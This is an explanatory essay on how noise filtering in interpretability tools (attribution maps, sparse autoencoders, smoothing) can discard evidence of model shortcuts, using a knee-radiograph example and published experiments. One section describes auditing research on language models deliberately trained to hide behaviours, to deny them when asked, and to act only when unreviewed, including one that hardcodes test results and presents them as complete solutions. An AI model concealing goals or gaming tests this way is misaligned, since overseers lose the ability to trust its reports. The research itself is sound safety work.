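# Filtering noise from interpretability outputs and the risk of losing evidence of shortcuts

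## Interpretability outputs, shortcuts and hidden objectives

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Its tools produce far more than anyone can read, such as a score for every pixel of an image or thousands of internal numbers for every word of a text. Much of this looks like noise, so most tools filter it, which means they remove, smooth or hide some of it before a person sees the rest. Filtering makes the output readable and keeps people from chasing meaningless patterns, but it can also discard the only visible sign that a model gets its answers in the wrong way.

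*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who must decide whether a trained image classifier is fit for a hospital to use in detecting arthritis in knee radiographs. In the accompanying experiments, the classifier grades the severity of each knee from 0 to 4, and it has learned to answer "Grade 2" whenever the radiograph carries a certain hospital tag, which has nothing to do with the joint. The engineer does not know that the classifier relies on this tag, but she has a tool that highlights the parts of each radiograph that influenced the grade.

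Their example involves no cleaned-up display, but suppose the tool's makers noticed that raw highlights come out speckled, so they had the software delete small, isolated bright spots before drawing the picture. In the raw picture, the tag was a small bright spot far from the joint. The cleaned picture shows only a faint glow around the knee, roughly where a radiologist would look, and the engineer approves the model. If the spot had been just speckle, deleting it would have spared her a pointless investigation. She can't tell from the cleaned picture whether the software removed noise or evidence of the shortcut.

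Nobody seems to have directly measured how often filters delete real evidence like the tag, as opposed to specks that would only have misled her. Any estimate has to be pieced together from experiments that each measure something related.

### What the tools compute

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's list. In a language model, each layer produces one such list, or vector, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A single number in a vector seldom has a meaning that a person could name.

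An attribution map, also known as a saliency map, skips over the activations and goes straight back to the input. It gives each part of the input a score for how much that part influenced the output. The simplest version for images takes the model's score $F_c$ for one class $c$ and differentiates it with respect to each pixel $x_p$:

$$M_p = \left|\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

If $M_p$ is large, a slight change to that pixel would change the score for class $c$ a lot. Each map therefore describes one image and one class. The engineer would see the hospital tag highlighted only if she opened a film that carries the tag and requested the map for Grade 2, which she has no particular reason to do. Even then, the map would only show which pixels influence the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not reveal how the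 network represents those pixels or uses them from layer to layer.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. The engineer would collect the activation vectors $h$ from one layer for a few hundred films, label each film by whether it carries the tag, and fit $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are the fitted weights and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new films, that layer contains information about the tag that a weighted sum can extract. Some of that success may come from the probe's flexibility, so researchers often fit a second probe to randomly assigned labels and compare the two probes' accuracy.

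With a probe, somebody must first think of the tag. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such guess. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

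Here $x$ is the activation vector (no longer the image). The encoder compares $x$ with a long list of learned patterns, one for each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, shifts each match by a constant, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets weak matches to zero. The result $f$ is much longer than $x$, and almost all of its entries, called latents, are zero. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent, then adds the results and a constant to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while a penalty or a hard limit keeps most latents at zero. To interpret a latent, people usually look at the inputs on which it is most active and try to name what those inputs have in common.

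This still leaves a lot to read, so some tools filter the output. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a set of language models with concealed behaviours and an AI agent that tries to uncover them. One of the agent's tools runs 50 generic prompts through the model under investigation and lists the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model then scores whether the latents at each position share a theme, and the tool discards the positions that score low. The paper's reason is that "incoherent positions likely reflect noise." Some such step was necessary because the raw lists were too long and noisy for the agent to use. But an incoherent position may not be noise, because a latent that responds to something unexpected might well appear among latents with which it shares no theme.

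### In the data, in the activations, in the answer

A hospital tag can be present in the data without being encoded in a model's activations, and it can be encoded there without affecting the grade. Using a tool that examines only one of these levels is therefore not enough to establish what happens at the next.

The tag is a spurious feature of the data because it correlates with the right answer but has no real connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding whether a feature is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. No statistic computed from the films could establish that a tag is clinically irrelevant while a narrowed joint space is relevant. The presence of a spurious feature also doesn't show that a given model uses it, since one model may rely on it while another trained on the same films may not.

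The information that a probe finds in a model can also go unused. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an example in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe can recover the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, although those parts no longer influence the model's answer.

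The tag becomes a shortcut only when the model relies on it. The term "shortcut" has no agreed formal definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three definitions in use: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny deliberate alterations break. The paper's own definition is comparative, and it is easier to follow in the knee case if the only possible answers are "Grade 2" and "not Grade 2".

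The shortcut bias compares two kinds of film pairs. In the first, both films have the same true answer but only one has the tag. In the second, the films match on the tag but have different true answers. Each pair scores 1 if the model gives both films the same answer and 0 if it does not, minus 1 if the true answers agree. A model that relies only on the tag gives different answers on the first kind of pair, scoring 0 − 1 = −1, and identical answers on the second, scoring 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is half the difference between the two average scores, here (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, which is the maximum. A model that grades the joint correctly scores 0 on both kinds of pair and has a bias of 0.

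This calculation uses the model's answers, so the result describes both the model and the data. The calculation also shows why ordinary testing can miss the problem. If every Grade 2 film in the collection has the tag and no other film does, the collection contains no pairs of either kind. A model that relies on the tag will then get the same score as one that relies on the knee, and the engineer has to examine the model's internals or find different films to tell them apart.

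### Hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it. The knee classifier has a shortcut but no hidden objective. It uses the tag to reach a grade, gives no account of its own workings that could be false, and does not resist inspection. With a hidden objective, the problem is the purpose of the outputs. One model in *AuditBench* steers conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached to it, and another favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. A user could find each individual reply competent.

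Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained these models to conceal their planted behaviour. After planting it, they used an automated system to extract confessions, rewrote those replies so that they revealed nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. Asking such a model about its aims is therefore a poor test, which is much of the reason to examine its activations instead.

The boundary between shortcuts and hidden objectives is less clear than the definitions suggest. Several of the fourteen planted behaviours are more like habits than goals (one model gets more and more peppy as a conversation goes on), so "hidden behaviour" is the safer term for the whole group. Another model hardcodes the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible and presents this as a complete solution, which looks like both a shortcut and a deception.

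Some hidden behaviours also appear only in specific circumstances. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained one model to omit warnings about clear dangers only when its instructions indicate that replies reach the user unreviewed. An auditor who samples prompts broadly will seldom trigger this behaviour. Any trace it leaves in an interpretability tool's output will therefore probably be rare in the sample, and rarity is a common reason for treating something as noise.

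### Why researchers plant shortcuts

If the engineer turns off the cleaning step and a bright spot appears in the corner of the film, the spot could reflect the model's reliance on the tag, or it could be an artifact produced by the interpretability method itself. If no spot appears, the model may not rely on the tag, or the method may be unable to detect this kind of cue. She can't judge the tool's accuracy, with or without the filter, because she doesn't know what a correct output would look like.

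Some shortcuts arise without anyone planting them. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied a model with one in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the model relied on the type of scanner. But such cases are known because somebody found the cue. Shortcuts that every tool missed are absent from the literature, so a count of known cases would overstate how reliable the tools and their filters are.

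Planting a shortcut avoids this problem. Adebayo and colleagues paste a cue onto the training images of one class and train a model on them. To test whether the model relies on the cue, they add it to images that lack it and that the model assigns to another class, then measure how often the answer switches to the class that had the cue in training. A model that switches more than 85% of the time counts as relying on the cue, while one that stays below 10% for every class and every cue in the study counts as normal. When an image contains the cue, the correct map for the first model puts all of the influence on the cue. If a map for the normal model highlights the cue, that is a false alarm, because the model does not use it. With both models, an experimenter can check whether a filter deletes true signs of the shortcut and whether it deletes false ones.

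Tests on language models need the same care. Before testing their method on models from *AuditBench*, Kane and colleagues screened the models and kept seven that showed the planted behaviour clearly enough compared with the original model. Separately, results on planted cases may not fully carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this sort may change a small and legible part of a model, which would make their models easier to audit than one whose problems emerged diffusely. A filter that keeps a planted shortcut might still remove a natural one that leaves a fainter trace.

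### Ablation as the test of use

Pasting a tag onto a film tests the model from outside. To find out whether the model uses something inside it, such as a latent or the direction that a probe has found, the basic test is ablation: remove the thing and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers may set the activations in question to zero or to their average over a dataset. With a sparse autoencoder they can subtract a chosen set $S$ of latents from the activation,

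$$\tilde{x} = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and let the model carry on from $\tilde{x}$.

A change in behaviour after removing part of a network proves little by itself, since removing almost anything large enough may disturb the network. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They test which of the latents aligned with a truthfulness probe affect whether the model answers "True" or "False". They remove those latents, count how many answers flip, and repeat this with the same number of randomly chosen latents. They also check that the model still gives one of the two valid answers, because a flip means nothing if the output has turned to gibberish.

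Activation patching, which is closely related to ablation, overwrites a model's activations with values from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "denoising" for inserting activations from a clean run into a corrupted one to see which of them restore the behaviour. This differs from denoising an interpretability output, which means cleaning it up.

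A model may use a component even when ablating it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which do little in normal operation and take over when the main one fails. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, removing one may leave the output unchanged, so each may look dispensable when tested alone. If the knee model had two internal routes from the tag to Grade 2, an engineer could ablate them one at a time, see no change either time, and discard both as noise.

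## What is called noise, and how to count what a filter discards

People use "noise" for four things: random variation in a tool's estimate, artifacts of the method, computations the model actually performs, and the model's reliance on a cue that people cannot see or find too absurd to believe. An engineer who discards two working routes from the hospital tag to Grade 2, because ablating either one changed nothing, is calling a real computation noise. Deleting random variation or an artifact does no harm, but deleting the trace of a real computation or a real cue destroys evidence. All four can look alike in the tool's output, so the engineer needs an experiment to tell them apart, and each of the obvious experiments sometimes gives misleading results.

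### Four things that pass for noise

If the bright spot in the corner of the film comes from random variation in the estimate, it should move or disappear when the engineer repeats the measurement with a new random seed or a new sample of films. Barez and colleagues recommend running the method several times with different seeds, scoring how similar the features or mechanisms from each pair of runs are, and reporting the average score.

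Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran a similar check on circuits, small sets of connections that researchers think produce a particular behaviour in a model. For three language models and three simple tasks, they redrew the list of prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561, well below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

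Not all of that instability comes from the tool. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, an early language model, one prompt at a time, and the standard deviation across prompts was still often about half the mean. With a standard fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. A connection may matter more on some inputs than on others. If the knee model uses the tag on one film in fifty, the relevant connection's score will vary from sample to sample, and averaging over films will bring it close to zero.

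Repeating a method doesn't expose its artifacts, because the method produces them every time. The engineer has to use a different method. For example, she could cover the film one patch at a time and record how the grade changes, to see whether the corner still matters. But two methods can disagree even when neither produces an artifact. On a task of naming a later year than the one in the prompt, Méloux and colleagues ran the same circuit-finding method with two settings and got one circuit of 10 connections and another of 28, with only three in common. The two circuits reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%. The model may contain several routes to the answer, or the error rate may be too coarse to distinguish a good circuit from a poor one.

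To test whether computation that people cannot read is noise, an engineer can ablate it. A latent may respond to inputs with nothing visible in common, yet removing it may still change the grade, so illegibility alone is a weak reason to drop it. Researchers have dropped dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, because they were illegible. An ablation can look harmless if backup components compensate for it or if the test inputs don't trigger the behavior. For example, Kane and colleagues trained a model to omit warnings only when nobody reviews its replies, and ablating the responsible component on ordinary prompts would change nothing.

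The remaining cues are those that people miss or dismiss. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers with the help of explanations. Participants who did not know which cue to look for never conclusively rejected the defective model with any of the three explanation methods. Among those who did know, only users of a method that scores named concepts rejected it, and only when the cue was visible, which excludes a blurred background. The better test is to alter the input by adding the tag to some films, removing it from others, and checking whether the grade changes accordingly. But a carefully chosen tiny change to the pixels will change almost any image classifier's answer, whether or not that change has anything to do with how the classifier normally works.

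### The argument from appearance

Most filters skip these tests and go by looks. Written out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. This output looks like noise.
2. A model does not use what looks like noise.
3. Therefore the tool may remove this output.

Sheshadri and colleagues come close to the opening premise when they discard incoherent positions as probable noise. That premise is as much about the viewer as about the output. Li and colleagues, whose measure of shortcut bias appeared earlier, define noise without reference to a viewer. They call a feature noise if knowing whether two inputs share it doesn't help predict whether they share a label. A pattern can therefore look like static to a person and still help predict whether inputs share a label. The premise then depends on whether models ignore what looks like noise to people.

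Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this for patterns in images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a model gets it wrong, usually in a way no person would notice. The changes look like faint static, and many researchers had treated the errors as a quirk of the model. The paper's alternative is that the static contains information. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, it treats a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

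$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Features that meet only the left-hand condition are useful but non-robust. They help on ordinary images, and a tiny change can reverse them.

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked another class at random and adjusted the pixels very slightly until the classifier predicted that class. They then labelled the photograph with the new class, so a photograph that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these altered, relabelled photographs and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

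The new classifier learned something useful from the tiny changes, so they were not meaningless. It got 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10% and a classifier trained on the original photographs got 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the new classifier got 87.9% and the one trained on the originals got 96.6%.

In a harder version, the old label determined the new one, so every dog might be relabelled as a frog. The visible content then consistently indicates the wrong answer, and a classifier that relied on what people see would get almost every real photograph wrong. The trained classifier still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively.

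Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that kept mainly the features used by a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, a classifier trained on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way got 42.2% of mildly attacked photographs right, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the originals. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was lower, at 84.5% compared with 94.1%. Removing patterns from the training data changes what a model learns, but a model still uses patterns that are removed only from its attribution map. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods which force explanations to look sensible can hide predictive features that the model uses.

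### What the replies change

The tiny changes in the experiment might contain faint traces of ordinary visible features, such as a very slight whiskeriness. To check this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear model on the relabelled photographs using only ten features that provably withstand small changes. With random new labels, this model got 23.5% of real photographs right, so visible features explain part of the result. With labels fixed by the original class, it got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence than the larger one.

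Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are quirks of a single classifier. Nakkiran searched for tiny changes to photographs that fool one classifier while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still recognise the original class. These changes fooled the target classifier 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained one 0.8% of the time. Changes made in the standard way fooled the fresh classifier 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran also trained classifiers on altered photographs, labelled with the wrong classes that the changes were meant to produce. The classifier trained on Nakkiran's changes got 2.5% of real photographs right, and the one trained on standard changes got 23.7% right.

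The engineer's test of altering the input goes wrong in these cases because the answer flips even though the altered pattern carries no information about the class and the model does not depend on it for ordinary images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, call this the difference between sensitivity and reliance. They accept Nakkiran's examples and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features.

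Some tests can tell the two apart. Crawford and colleagues measured how strongly images altered to fool one classifier affected others trained on the same data. For an ordinary classifier under a weak attack, 39.6% of the successful alterations barely affected the others, compared with 0.2% under a stronger attack. The quirks were also fragile. After a random combination of flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 85.7% of specially built non-transferring examples went back to their original class, while 95.1% of standard ones kept the wrong class. The engineer could therefore train a second model on the same films and see whether the tag changes its grades too. This test works for shortcuts because they come from the data. A negative result would not justify dismissing signs of a hidden objective planted in one model, since a second model would not be expected to share it.

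Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that non-robust features are useful only for one style of training. They trained networks on images that contained little besides these features and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, networks trained with labels reached about 65% of the natural-image accuracy. Networks trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image without using labels, reached about 7%. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" and that people are right to find them meaningless. This is a fair criticism of the word "features", but it does not justify filtering, because shortcuts are what the engineer is trying to find.

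Other explanations concern how the network represents features. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions for different features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that an attack nudges many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. The combined change looks like static because people would not group those features together.

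Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, could check this in small networks whose overlaps they knew. If $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the hidden directions from which the network reads off classes $j$ and $k$, the best small change for pushing the answer from $j$ to $k$ is

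$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

An attack algorithm without access to this formula found changes that matched it with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored 0. The changes looked arbitrary, but the formula predicted them almost entirely. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause this vulnerability but is not the only possible cause, while Gorton and Lewis think it may be the main one. If they are right, some of what looks like noise reflects computation that people can't read, and that is not a reason to delete it.

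Models therefore do not always ignore what looks like noise, though they may well ignore most of it. None of these experiments examined the output of an interpretability tool, so they do not show what share of the speckle in a real attribution map corresponds to something the model uses.

### The opposite error

It would be equally wrong to conclude that an output must mean something because it looks odd. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional content, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem in neural networks. In its example, a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, processed 300 sentences from film reviews.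 Several of the model's internal measurements correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

If the engineer correlates 16,384 latents with the presence of the tag and accepts anything significant at the 5% level, she should expect around 800 hits even if none of the latents has anything to do with it. Correcting for the number of tests removes most of those. For effects too large to be chance, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with randomised weights, and believing the result only if the trained network's result differs clearly from theirs. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, just under 5%.

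Attribution maps also produce this kind of false finding in trained models. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a tag onto dog photographs and compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Plain gradient maps averaged 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that did not. On knee radiographs, the model that relied on the shortcut scored higher, but the gap was modest, at 0.51 against 0.42. An engineer who treated every highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut would have rejected the sound dog classifier at least as readily as the defective one. A filter that removed the highlight from the sound model's map would have helped her avoid that mistake.

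### Counting what a filter discards

Filters will therefore remove some real evidence and some false findings, and the useful question is how much of each. Two numbers are easy to confuse here. The erasure rate is the share of the real shortcut evidence that the filter drops. The hit rate among discards is the share of the dropped items that are real shortcut evidence. In the vocabulary of medical testing, they are the miss rate and the false omission rate. If there are $R$ real items in total, the filter drops $D$ items, and $H$ of the dropped items are real, then

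$$\text{erasure rate} = \frac{H}{R}, \qquad \text{hit rate among discards} = \frac{H}{D}, \qquad \text{erasure rate} = \text{hit rate} \times \frac{D}{R}$$

When the filter drops far more items than there are real ones, $D/R$ is large, so the erasure rate can be very high even if the hit rate is tiny.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a sparse autoencoder has 16,384 latents, 40 of which carry shortcuts, and that a filter drops 819 latents, or 5%. If the filter drops shortcut latents at the same rate as others, it should lose about 2 of the 40. But filters tend to remove whatever is rare, incoherent or extreme, and traces of a shortcut may well be all three. If the filter drops shortcut latents at eight times the average rate, it loses 16 of them, or 40%, yet they make up only 2% of the discards. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen discards has about a $(1-h)^{50}$ chance of finding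 no shortcut latent, where $h$ is the fraction of discards that carry shortcuts.

| Shortcut latents dropped, out of 40 | Erasure rate | Hit rate among the 819 discards | Chance that a sample of 50 contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (dropping unrelated to shortcuts) | 5% | 0.2% | 88% |
| 16 (eight times the average rate) | 40% | 2.0% | 37% |
| 40 (all of them) | 100% | 4.9% | 8% |

So a filter that hides 40% of the evidence has better than a one-in-three chance of passing this review, even on the generous assumption that the reviewer recognises every shortcut latent she sees. She would probably report that she had looked through the discards and found only junk. Her report would be true, but it would miss that shortcut latents are almost thirteen times as common among the discards in this case as among the latents the filter kept, where 24 of 15,565 carry a shortcut.

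A clean sample sets only a loose upper limit on the hit rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is the hit rate $h$ at which $n$ blanks in a row would occur 5% of the time. Solving $(1-h)^n = 0.05$ gives $h$ of roughly $3/n$, or 6% for 50 samples. Six percent of 819 is 49, which is more than all the shortcut latents in the example, so 50 blanks do not rule out that the filter dropped every one. To show with the same confidence that it dropped fewer than four, the reviewer would have to read about 430 of the 819 and find no shortcut latents. Whether that is worth her time depends on how the harm from a missed shortcut compares with the time lost to a wasted investigation.

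Outside an invented example, nobody would know that there are 40 shortcut latents. If the reviewer finds one or two, she can estimate how many the filter dropped, but she also needs the number it kept to calculate the erasure rate. At a rate of 24 in 15,565, she would expect to read about 650 of the kept latents for each shortcut latent she found. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a tag as a shortcut, identifying the latents that respond to it, and counting how many are missing after the filter runs. Natural shortcuts may not leave similar traces, though.

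### When several latents carry one shortcut

Seeing one latent that responds to the tag may be enough to make the engineer suspicious, so the count so far, which treats every lost latent as lost evidence, may overstate the loss. Suppose the 40 latents in the example carry ten shortcuts, four latents each, and the filter still drops 40% of the latents. If it drops each latent independently, the chance that all four latents for a given shortcut disappear is $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%. All ten shortcuts would most likely still have at least one visible latent, despite the loss of 16 latents.

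The independence assumption is the weak point because, if the tag is rare, every latent that responds to it is likely to be rare too, and a filter that drops rare latents will tend to drop all four together. At the extreme, it removes all the latents for four of the shortcuts and none for the other six. The erasure rate per latent is 40% whether or not the latents are dropped independently, but the erasure rate per shortcut can range from about 3% to 40%. A study of a filter should also report the rate per shortcut, since that is closer to what the engineer could lose.

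Redundancy can also make a filter more likely to discard evidence of a shortcut. If four latents each carry a quarter of the tag's effect, a filter that drops weak effects may remove them all, though it would have kept a single latent that carried the whole effect. If each of the four is enough on its own to produce the grade, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination, a careful toolmaker who keeps only latents that pass an individual ablation test would delete all four. Ablating them together would reveal the shortcut, but someone must first suspect that they belong together, which is harder once the tool has hidden some of them.

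## Smoothing attribution maps

The software in the knee example deleted isolated bright spots from a finished attribution map. Researchers have developed less crude filters. The best known averages gradients over many noisy copies of the X-ray, and another removes fine detail from the gradient before the map is drawn. Whether the hospital tag stays visible depends on how the filter works and on what kind of cue the tag is to the network.

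### Where the grain comes from

The software computes the gradient of the Grade 2 score at every pixel by running the film through the network and then working backwards through the layers with the chain rule. It then drops the signs and converts the numbers into shades of grey.

The conversion can also filter the map. A few pixels tend to have far larger gradients than the rest, and scaling brightness to the largest would leave most of the map black. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the averaging method, therefore caps the values at the 99th percentile. On a film of 299 by 299 pixels, the cap applies to about 890 pixels, roughly the area of a 30-by-30 tag. The tag would still be among the brightest areas, but the engineer couldn't tell whether it mattered slightly more than the joint or fifty times more.

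Even with the cap, gradient maps look speckled. *SmoothGrad* suggests that this is because the score changes unevenly at small scales. Many networks consist of units that output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, so the gradient jumps whenever a unit crosses its threshold. Two films that look identical may therefore have quite different gradients. The paper concedes that the speckle may instead be accurate, with scattered pixels really mattering to the network's decision.

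It does not settle the matter, because it evaluates maps by visual inspection and favors those that highlight the object rather than the background. By that standard, a map that correctly shows a model's reliance on a hospital tag is worse than one that misses that reliance.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the film, computes the gradient, repeats this $N$ times and takes the average:

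$$M_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x F_c(x+n_i), \qquad n_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The recommended noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range from the darkest to the lightest value, and about 50 copies are enough. If the gradient fluctuates independently from copy to copy, averaging the gradients of 50 copies shrinks the fluctuations by a factor of about seven.

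As $N$ grows, the average approaches the gradient of a smoothed version of the score. The smoothing averages the score over nearby films, not over neighbouring pixels, so a tiny tag can stay small and sharp in the map if the score responds to it in much the same way in most of the noisy copies.

What the averaging suppresses is a response that changes quickly as the film changes. Suppose that along some direction the score goes up and down like a wave with period $\lambda$. Averaging multiplies the gradient of that wave by

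$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

A wave with a period of $10\sigma$ keeps 82% of its gradient, while one with a period of $2\sigma$ keeps less than 1%. Using SmoothGrad therefore means treating sensitivity that reverses over such short distances as unimportant. Dark letters on a pale film should easily survive 15% noise. A faint pattern like those Ilyas and colleagues used to train their classifiers might not, although averaging would preserve the gradient of a response that rises steadily with the pattern.

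The added noise also pushes some pixels below black or above white, where no real film has values, so the gradients there describe how the network behaves on impossible inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the share of out-of-range values as high as 12.62% and proposes adjusting the noise to reduce it.

### Cutting out fine detail

A low-pass filter blurs an attribution map across neighbouring pixels. It splits the map into spatial frequencies, removes the highest and recombines the rest. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) built one called FORGrad in *Saliency strikes back*. They had noticed that gradient maps contain more fine detail than maps from methods that alter the input and measure the change in the model's output, and that the latter usually score better. But those methods took between six and ten minutes on 100 images, while a plain gradient took under a second, so a fast way to improve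 gradient maps would be useful.

Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the fine detail to max-pooling, a step that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. When the derivative is passed backward through this step, all of it goes to the position that held the largest value and the rest of the window gets zero, which produces a checkerboard pattern. Average-pooling spreads the derivative across the window, so the pattern is much weaker. Striding, where a layer skips positions as it moves across the image, has a similar effect to max-pooling. An untrained network showed the same jump in fine detail at each max-pooling step, so this part of the detail can't be evidence of anything the model learned.

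That justifies removing the checkerboard, but the filter also removes all other detail that fine. To choose the cut-off, Muzellec and colleagues tried a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and kept the one with the highest average faithfulness. Faithfulness compares the results of two tests. One adds pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and measures how quickly the class probability rises. The other deletes pixels from the full image in the same order and measures how quickly the probability falls.

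On a new set of photographs, filtering raised the faithfulness of plain gradients from 0.18 to 0.27 and of SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37. A second measure, which compares attributions with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, barely changed (0.40 to 0.39 and 0.45 to 0.44). Muzellec and colleagues explained this by the second measure's bias towards fine detail, and showed that random maps score higher on it when they are finer. The faithfulness measure could have the opposite bias, since deleting a solid patch may damage an object more than deleting the same number of scattered pixels.

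They also checked that the filtered gradient predicts the model's response to small input changes almost as well as the original does, and concluded that the fine detail is "non-informative". That seems too strong for the engineer's purposes. If one film in fifty carries the tag, the cut-off that works best on average could still ruin the map for that film.

In one of the FORGrad paper's examples, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image, so on a 224-pixel image the finest surviving pattern repeats about every 22 pixels. An ideal filter with that cut-off would reduce an isolated 5-by-5 spot to about 15% of its original height and spread it over a much wider area. A cue made of thin strokes could fade even more, because FORGrad filters the signed gradient. If brightening the strokes raises the score and brightening the gaps between them lowers it, the positive and negative values cancel and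 may leave almost nothing.

### Do models rely on fine-grained cues?

This matters because networks can use fine patterns as well as coarse ones, as Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) show in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* They first made artificial images in four classes, one of which used only a narrow band of frequencies. Networks learned that class first even when the band was the highest of the four, contrary to the idea that they always start with coarse patterns.

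For real photographs, Wang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and ranked the frequencies by how much each removal increased the network's error. They then kept only the top 5% of frequencies for that class in every test image. A standard network still recognised 80% of zebras, but it also labelled about 12% of the other animals and vehicles as zebras. For container ships, the figures were 54% and 19%. Most other classes became nearly unrecognisable, with only 2% of oxen identified. Wang and colleagues use the term "frequency shortcut" for a small set of frequencies that is enough for the network to recognise a class. These shortcuts aren't always fine-grained. The zebra shortcut appears to be mostly texture, and zebras stand out at middle and high frequencies, but a network trained on images with scrambled textures learned a shape-based shortcut for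 Siamese cats.

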